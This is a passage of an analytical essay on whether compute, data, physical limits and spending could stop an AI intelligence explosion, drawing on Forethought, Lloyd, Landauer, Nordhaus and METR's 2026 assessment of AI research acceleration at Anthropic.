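Davidson has since conceded much of the point. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he says that software might progress half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and "very plausibly block" a software explosion. The middle value of r in his model with Houlden was about 1.2, so halving it gives about 0.6, well below the threshold. Some of this reduction may be double counting, because Forethought had already lowered its estimates to allow for fixed compute.

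But the past may also be a poor guide to what researchers could find at today's scale. Forethought suggests in its notes that each increase in compute opens up a new pool of algorithms. If compute were frozen at 10^32 FLOP per training run, researchers might find a much richer pool than people have found so far. In that case, a software explosion could be possible with a larger stock of compute but not with a smaller one. This is speculative, since nobody knows what algorithms work at 10^32 FLOP, but it is one of the few ways compute itself could create a threshold.

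### Training takes time

Compute also limits how quickly a laboratory can complete each loop. As Forethought pointed out, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run, but shorter runs leave less time to find the next gain. If the first run takes 90 days and each one takes half as long as the last, researchers have less than six days to find the fifth gain, and they have to test their ideas on the same chips used for training.

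Algorithms that work best at large scale make this harder, because a shorter run on the same chips uses fewer FLOP. By Forethought's figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 28-fold at 10^17 FLOP and sixfold at 10^15. A new algorithm that scaled the same way would lose almost four-fifths of its advantage if a developer cut the run a hundredfold. Shortening training would then undo part of the efficiency gain that was supposed to make shorter runs possible.

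Experiments take time as well, and some have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual model ignores this, so in that model a sudden, very large increase in researchers produces almost unlimited progress at once. They doubt that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models, could make that much progress in five minutes. The economist Philip Trammell proposes a version in which the current level of software limits how much difference extra research can make at any one time. His version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

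Training time therefore sets a minimum for Ord's generation time unless developers keep making their training runs smaller, which would mean giving up capability.

### Running out of data

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of their progress so far has come from more and better data. Davidson used to hear that a shortage of data would prevent an intelligence explosion, so he looked for the most serious bottlenecks he could find. He concluded that they would slow the explosion but not stop it.

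He isn't worried about the quantity of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Quality is more of a problem. Companies improve their data by drawing on what people already know, for instance by paying experts to record how they solve a problem. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

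Davidson thinks AI models can produce their own training data. A model can think about a problem for longer than usual and then learn from the improved answer, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But producing data this way takes more effort than copying it from experts.

The other difficulty he describes is the lack of training material on new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an automated researcher invents a replacement, the next model will have nothing comparable to learn from, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough for a system that needs many examples. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them again when it has to work with its own inventions.

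Davidson argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount. In the earlier example, each doubling of efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If every doubling took 50 per cent longer, they would fit into 12 months. The process would start more slowly but accelerate just as before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

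This works only if the handicap stays constant. If each improvement above human level takes more effort to teach than the last, doubling times will shorten more slowly and may eventually stop shortening. Davidson also says that AI would need "scarce compute" to produce data above human level. Transformer cites guesses that developers already use around 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. If the stock of chips is fixed, a shortage of data therefore becomes partly a shortage of compute.

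Sceptics doubt that AI could produce the data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that people learn only from experience, such as judging which ideas are promising or coordinating dozens of projects. The data often exist only in people's heads, or depend on studies that nobody has done. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. He says this work depends on a few experts, and that developers who rush it will "just produce slop."

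Davidson replies that people confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images and sound. He expects that if AI developed a method that learned as efficiently as people do, it would work for most jobs, including ones it wasn't developed on. AI could then learn a job from about as much data as a human trainee needs. A thousand people who recorded their work for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience.

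Davidson is probably right that learning methods transfer better than trained networks. But AI has to find such a method first, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be bad at inventing new approaches. Davidson accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and Reed expects many small delays to add several years to a take-off. Neither has shown that data would set a permanent limit. If the data bottleneck is real, it is more likely to postpone an explosion than to prevent one, except where making the data uses up compute.

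### When compute sets the pace

Compute matters least if researchers can test ideas for large models in small experiments. More labour can then make up for a fixed stock of chips, and whether software takes off depends mainly on r.

Compute becomes central if useful experiments have to grow with the models, or if most new algorithms help only in larger training runs. If ρ is negative in the formula and automated researchers are so numerous that adding more makes no difference, the pace of research is the ceiling multiplied by K, so it rises only as fast as the compute for experiments. If compute grows exponentially, software efficiency eventually does too, with r doublings for each doubling of compute. With an r of 1.2, growth in software efficiency would keep accelerating if labour were the only input, but it would settle at 1.2 doublings a year if there were a hard compute bottleneck and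 compute doubled every year.

This result is a problem for the argument that more compute must lead to an explosion, because the findings that make compute most important also imply that steadily growing compute produces steady growth. Automation could still speed up research several-fold before reaching the ceiling, which might be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion. But to keep accelerating after that, AI would have to speed up the supply of compute itself, which would mean waiting for factories to be built.

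## How long can compute keep growing?

If research moves only as fast as the supply of compute, its progress depends on how long that supply can keep growing. Compute has never reached a maximum, but its growth can slow long before it stops. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the number of calculations a computer performs per joule of energy doubled every year and a half between 1946 and 2000, but has since taken about 2.7 years to double. Over 23 years, the slower pace gives a 370-fold improvement, while the faster one would have given more than 40,000-fold. AI developers made up for the slowdown by buying far more chips.

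### The present pace

Epoch AI, cited by Ord, estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, doubling every six months. Part of the growth comes from cheaper computation. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as it did the year before.

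Rising budgets contribute more. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of this money goes to AI, but if spending on AI chips grew at the same rate, the amount of compute bought each year would rise about 2.5-fold.

Developers can get the rest of the fourfold growth by making training runs longer, giving the biggest runs a larger share of their chips, or calculating with less precise numbers. None of these can continue for long, because a training run can use at most all of a company's chips and each number needs at least one bit.

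### One kilogram of matter

The most distant limits come from physics. To perform a logical operation, a computer has to change from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change, which gets shorter as the energy rises. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, shows that a computer with an average energy of E can perform at most

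2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among many processors makes no difference to the total, because each one then runs proportionately slower. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

A computer that reached this speed would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than about one error per ten billion operations. Even at that rate, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

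Lloyd also gives a lower figure for matter that doesn't explode. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit that could change 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform about 10^40 operations per second.

A server card carrying Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, weighs about a kilogram and performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Its speed would have to double 83 times to reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, and 119 times to reach the absolute maximum. Each FLOP takes thousands of simple logical operations, so the true gaps are perhaps a dozen doublings smaller. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap from the computers of around 2000, and thought the law was highly unlikely to last that long.

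Even these limits are not far away if compute keeps multiplying. Todd estimates that the world has enough compute to run about 100 million GPT-5-level workers, and that one H100 can run about ten. That is equivalent to ten million H100s, or 10^22 FLOP per second. If the total tripled every year, as the stock of AI chips has recently done, it would take about 90 years to match a computer that used the Earth's entire mass at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter.

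Hutter thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he sees so much room for improvement that turning the planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to one. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier, in which case the result might look more like the industrial revolution, or something less spectacular.

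### The energy needed to erase a bit

Heat sets a much nearer limit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever its value was. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

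An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. The operation needs to erase far fewer. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for an operation on 4-bit numbers, and that 16-bit numbers need about 16 times as much circuitry. If every switch erased a bit, the H100 would be 12 to 19 doublings of efficiency short of Landauer's limit.

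That limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can work out the input from the output. An AND operation gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible computer avoids the loss by keeping the inputs. One reversible operation takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

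Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only reversible operations, so in principle there is no minimum amount of energy that computation requires. In practice, a machine that makes errors still has to use energy to erase them. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones, but Ho and colleagues point out that chipmakers would have to substantially redesign their devices to use this approach.

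### The ceiling for present chips

Nearly all of today's processors use a silicon technology called CMOS. To find its limit, Ho and colleagues add up the energy needed to switch the transistors and the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

E is the energy per operation, N is the number of transistors switched (each with one wire), and Q is the energy lost at each switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

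Transistor energy, wire capacitance and operating voltage are all hard to reduce much further. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably despite thermal noise. The capacitance of the wires hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues doubt that a practical chip could work below 0.1 volts.

They gave each quantity a plausible range, repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, and calculated the efficiency for each combination. Their central estimate is a 207-fold improvement on the H100, or a little under eight doublings. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the range is about five to ten doublings. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate around 2044. Newer chips have presumably made some of this improvement already.

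In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) calculates that a desktop computer needs about ten trillion times less energy per operation than ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. He concludes that further miniaturisation could overcome the physical limits on accelerating growth. But that improvement took about 43 doublings of energy efficiency, and if Ho and colleagues are right, silicon chips have far fewer left. Continuing at the old rate would require a new technology. Ho and colleagues leave several candidates out of their estimate, including reversible, optical and analogue computers.

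The ceiling on efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and as efficient as the central estimate allows, computation would cost about 2,200 times less, assuming the price of electricity stayed the same. A developer with a fixed budget could then quadruple its computing power every year for five or six years in total, but only if the price of computation fell much faster than it has so far.

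### Power, memory and the supply of chips

Chips become only about 30 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so quadrupling training compute every year would mean roughly tripling power use every year if nothing else changed. Longer training runs and calculations with less precise numbers reduce this, but power use still has to rise quickly.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, some 3,700 times as much. A data centre whose power tripled every year would reach that level in under eight years, and one whose power doubled every year would take about twelve. Long before then, developers would be competing with everyone else for electricity, and meeting the demand would require new power stations.

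A single data centre that used all the world's electricity, with chips at the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate, would have roughly 770,000 times the compute of one the size of Colossus 2 filled with H100s. That is about 20 doublings, or ten years of growth at fourfold a year.

The energy used to move data in and out of memory could lower these figures. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules, over thirty times as much energy as one 16-bit calculation, so chips have to reuse data many times once they have fetched it. The ceiling of 207 is based mainly on the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so it may be too high for a program that moves a lot of data. Moving data would be an even bigger problem for Lloyd's atomic-scale computers, where copying 10^23 bits of memory in and out through a connection that carries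 10^12 bits a second would take thousands of years.

Chip supply is already tight. Todd reports that the price of compute rose by about 30 per cent over four months in early 2026, after years of falling. The rise could reflect a temporary shortage or the start of a longer trend, but it shows that demand can grow faster than supply even when manufacturers are expanding quickly.

### Money

Money may limit the growth before physics does. If the four companies' annual spending of $725 billion kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $7 trillion in 2030 and $39 trillion in 2033. The 2033 figure is more than the whole world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. In under nine years, annual spending would pass $100 trillion, close to the value of everything the world produces in a year.

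The world economy will be larger by then, but ordinary growth of 5 per cent a year in money terms would delay reaching the limit by less than a year. Growth in spending on compute must therefore slow within about a decade unless the economy starts growing much faster.

Here are the limits side by side:

| Limit | Starting point | Gap | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a kilogram of matter turned into energy (Lloyd) | H100 | 5 × 10^35 | 119 |
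| Speed of a kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | H100 | 10^25 | 83 |
| Energy per operation without reversible computing (Landauer) | H100 | 5,000 to 500,000 | 12 to 19 |
| Energy efficiency of present chip technology (Ho and colleagues) | H100 | 207 | 8 |
| World electricity | Colossus 2 | 3,700 | 12 |
| Annual spending of $100 trillion | $725 billion | 138 | 7 |

The gaps in efficiency and power multiply, so compute has more room to grow than either row shows on its own. But spending can double only about seven more times, and it has recently been doubling about every 15 months.

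Compute would keep growing even if spending on it were limited. If budgets grew only as fast as the economy, at 5 per cent a year, and the price of computation kept falling by 30 per cent a year, compute would still double about every 20 months. This would be the kind of exponential growth that the open-ended view expects, though at less than a third of the present pace. If the price then stopped falling because chips had reached their limits, compute could grow no faster than the economy unless spending on it took a rising share of the economy.

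### When AI pays for its own compute

AI might avoid this slowdown if it makes the economy, or at least spending on AI, grow fast enough. Todd describes a feedback loop in which AI companies spend their revenue on compute, which helps them earn more. This loop can run without AI doing any research, as long as customers pay for the results.

By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes this apparently super-exponential growth to Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold.

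If one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another's grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold a year when the faster one earns a tenth of the total, and 6.8-fold when it earns half. The combined growth rate keeps rising although neither company has sped up, but it can never exceed tenfold. Someone who fitted a growth exponent to the combined figures could easily mistake this for runaway growth.

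Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual growth rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this couldn't last because there wasn't enough compute. By the end of July, Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year, according to Reuters, and in August The Business Times put OpenAI's annual revenue above $40 billion. Together, these revenues equal about a seventh of what the four large technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The comparison is loose, because those companies also buy equipment for their other businesses, but it suggests that AI revenue does not yet cover the full cost of AI compute. Investors and older businesses still provide much of the money.

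The growth equation shows when this loop would run away. Suppose that revenue is proportional to C^s, where C is the stock of compute, and that companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on chips at a constant price. Then

dC/dt = kC^s

so s is the growth exponent. If doubling the compute more than doubles revenue, s is above 1 and growth accelerates.

If the stock of chips tripled each year, revenue growth implies an s of about 1.06 for 2024 and about 1.4 for 2025. But revenue also rose because software improved and more people learned to use it, so the effect of compute alone must be smaller, and could well be below 1.

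The loop also has limits. If manufacturers can't make more chips, extra revenue only drives up the price. Todd suggests that if AI could fully replace an office worker, the rent for an H100 might rise from about $2 an hour towards a typical wage of $50. Chip owners would have a strong incentive to build more, but for a while each dollar would buy only a twenty-fifth as much compute. Total revenue also can't outgrow what customers can pay. About half the world's output, or roughly $60 trillion a year, goes to workers. At their 2025 growth rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would reach that annual revenue in a little over four years, so either their growth will slow or the economy will change dramatically.

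### Nordhaus's tests

Economists have studied whether computing is already pushing the economy towards such a change. The economist Nordhaus starts with a model in which workers and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce everything, and the information capital improves at a steady rate. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between information capital and workers.

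If σ is below 1, workers remain a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. Growth speeds up if σ is above 1, because information capital takes over more and more of production and the economy can use its output to make more of it. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and computers that improve by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80.

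Nordhaus's model provides a serious economic argument that steadily improving computers could be enough to cause an explosion, even though nobody in the model uses AI to improve AI. But growth never becomes infinite at a finite date, because the growth rate rises only exponentially. Nordhaus defines a "singularity" as economic growth above 20 per cent a year, which his simulation reaches when capital receives about 80 per cent of all income.

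He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper. Across 89 kinds of consumption in the United States between 1929 and 2012, goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. The effect reduced overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, even a strong shift the other way could only raise growth to the rate of the fastest sector. For a singularity, computers would have to replace workers in production, so he tested for signs of that, again with American data:

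| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | σ too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80 per cent only around 2100 |
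| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It has, but slowly | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Hidden progress in computing shows up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". He published a final version of the paper in 2021. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a slightly different set of tests, which includes the price of capital and the growth of wages. Neither of these two tests showed an approaching singularity.

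The tests are good evidence that decades of exponential growth in computing had not made the whole economy accelerate by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. The data end before the present surge in investment, and the dates around 2100 come from simple extrapolation, even though capital's share would rise along a curve in his own model. More importantly, if AI becomes able to replace most workers only at a late stage, σ could rise quickly, and the earlier statistics would show little sign of it.

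David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reached a very different result in 2020 by fitting a random growth process to world output over thousands of years. In his central projection, output goes to infinity around the middle of this century. One forum commenter pointed out that the model leaves out the tendency of slow periods to continue, and thought that the past forty years or so of relative stagnation should delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years. The same commenter suggested that population growth may have caused the earlier acceleration. If so, the fitted curve alone is no reason to expect another acceleration, as the failure of von Foerster's equation has already shown. When someone suggested that Nordhaus's method is more trustworthy, another participant replied that the two models are detailed in different ways, since Roodman's includes random variation and Nordhaus's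 depends on more economic theory.

Roodman's long record includes real accelerations in growth, but we can't tell from it, or from either model, whether AI will cause another. Nordhaus identifies signs to look for, and his tests are well worth repeating with data from the 2020s.

### Ceilings far below the physical limits

An intelligence explosion could also end while there was still plenty of compute left to build. Ord lists several ceilings it might reach.

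The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't win a hopelessly unbalanced game or predict a chaotic system. Limited resources set a lower ceiling, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Silicon chips and neural networks may set lower ceilings still. The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing, and the best neural network may be far below the best program that could run on the same chip.

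A lack of training data could stop progress earlier still, or progress might stall because of some flaw in the AI that started the process. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end in omniscience, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

A ceiling may give little warning. In the standard equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is an eighth of K, only three doublings below it, growth is just 12.5 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling. If A had been quadrupling every year, most of the slowdown would come within about the next two years. A long record of steady growth therefore gives almost no information about how far away the ceiling is.

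Real ceilings don't have to follow this equation, and some limit how fast compute grows rather than how much there can be. If the world's factories could make only a fixed number of chips each year, and the chips never improved or wore out, the stock of chips would grow in a straight line without limit, but each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

The 83 doublings between an H100 and Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter are compatible with all these outcomes. At a steady two doublings a year, computers would reach that figure in about 42 years. With strong enough feedback, they could complete most of the doublings within a few years. If budgets stopped growing and no new technology replaced silicon, they might never complete more than ten.

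## Has AI progress sped up, and was compute the cause?

If AI is already helping to build better AI, progress should have sped up. The most detailed evidence is from one company and appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and figures for headcount and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

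The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade.

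The confidence interval doesn't cover every choice an analyst has to make. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. One such choice is when the faster trend begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own figures from the spring, when the newest model was Claude Mythos Preview. If the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold acceleration. If it started one model later, with Opus 4.6, the acceleration was 4.28-fold. The higher figure comes almost entirely from a jump of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

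Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR had more models to work with, including three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because of these newer models.

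### The part compute played

In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress had sped up, and suggested that Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large increase in compute. METR, which could check this against Anthropic's records, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Compute could still be responsible for much of the progress. Suppose compute and software efficiency each triple every year, or double about 1.6 times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about four and a half points to the ECI. A doubling of compute should add about the same, since effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each would then add about seven points a year, or about 14 in total.

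Now suppose the total doubles to 28 points a year while compute keeps tripling. Compute still adds seven points, so software has to add the other 21. Compute did not contribute to the acceleration, but if it stopped growing, progress would be at least a quarter slower. The slowdown would be larger if some of the new algorithms work only in ever bigger training runs.

By the same arithmetic, the overall pace would double if software added 21 points instead of seven, but that would require its efficiency to rise 27-fold a year instead of threefold. METR's staff had similarly thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and so much progress depends on compute that other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Either Anthropic's software research has sped up enormously, or part of the rise in the index comes from something else, such as better training on the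 kinds of task in benchmarks.

METR's finding is also limited to the compute used for training, but laboratories use compute for other things, such as running AI research assistants. If Anthropic sharply increased the compute it uses to run them, as OpenAI did, some of the acceleration came from both AI and compute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites Garicano and Imas, who think Anthropic probably owes much of its acceleration to investing money and other resources at a faster rate. They don't settle how much AI contributed.

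The evidence from Anthropic therefore counts against the simplest compute argument, that ever larger training runs make progress ever faster. It is compatible with the argument that compute matters because it runs the AI systems that help with research.

### How much came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

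So far AI has mostly assisted human researchers. METR heard from Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions were not the main source of the speed-up, though it saw some signs that they would soon matter more.

The company's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

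Even a true twelvefold gain in productivity might not speed up research very much. If labour contributes one-third and compute two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for a leading AI company, then 12 times the labour makes software research only 2.3 times as fast. So the polls and the benchmark scores need not conflict. But if the true gain was only twofold, research would go just 26 per cent faster, and AI could not explain most of a doubling.

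### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

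Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to speed up too. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published much more detail about its own research.

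McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it leaves outsiders with little beyond the AECI scores. They can't check the 80 per cent figure or METR's statement that it saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. If correct, that statement would matter a great deal to the dispute about compute bottlenecks. But METR isn't confident of it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

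In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

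### Was Anthropic only catching up?

A company that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than they do for a while, because it knows its goal is achievable and can often find out how others reached it. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was this kind of catching up. One reason METR gives for why it might be overstating the acceleration is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

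One way to test this is to include other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration then falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

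Catching up can't explain progress beyond the level that rivals have reached, so this objection will be much weaker if Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of everyone else's and the company keeps up its new pace. For now, 1.4 seems a better guide to the industry than 1.9, although it depends on the same index and the same kind of well-specified task.

### The acceleration of 2024

The industry as a whole had already sped up once. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the ECI rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. METR's comparison period for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so the old pace in that comparison was already fast.

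In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted seven shapes to the record of AI progress: a straight line, a straight line with a bend, a separate trend for reasoning models, and four curves that could bend only upwards. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it tested. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models.

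Compute helped make the speedup possible because developers found a new use for it in reinforcement learning, not because its growth suddenly sped up. This new use took little compute to scale up at first, so *METR Time Horizons* expects progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. If so, the gains from the fast years would remain, and later models would still be more capable than the old trend implied.

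The public record doesn't yet show that slowdown or clearly show a second acceleration. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. This is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's scores for the spring gave that reading some support. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only one point above it. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this reading out because their scores continue the steeper trend.

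He may be right about Anthropic. But if the acceleration appears only in unreleased models, nobody outside the laboratories can see it until those models come out. Comparing internal models with public ones can also mislead, because a company tests its unreleased models soon after training, while public models are plotted by release date, perhaps months later. If the last few points on a graph are unreleased models and the rest are public ones, the line bends upwards a little even if the laboratory's pace hasn't changed. An analyst can avoid this by dating every model the same way.

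### Longer tasks, and the end of the ruler

METR measures progress in a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes skilled people. It gives each model tasks that such people have also done, fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, called the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

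These two rates are far enough apart that the acceleration is probably real, but the estimate for any one model is rough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a first estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, with a statistical range from under two hours to more than 20. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and a staff member says they have no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At one doubling every 89 days, a factor-of-two error equals about three months of progress.

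The result also depends heavily on the required success rate and the kind of work. At an 80 per cent success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a computer by looking at the screen.

By the spring of 2026, when an acceleration caused by AI might have begun, the best models were nearly too capable for METR's test, the best-known measure of such an acceleration. METR could estimate only that the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it considers any value above that unreliable with its present tasks. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50 per cent only on tasks longer than any in the test. The estimate of that length depends on the assumed shape of the curve,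 and a few lucky or unlucky results can move it by many hours.

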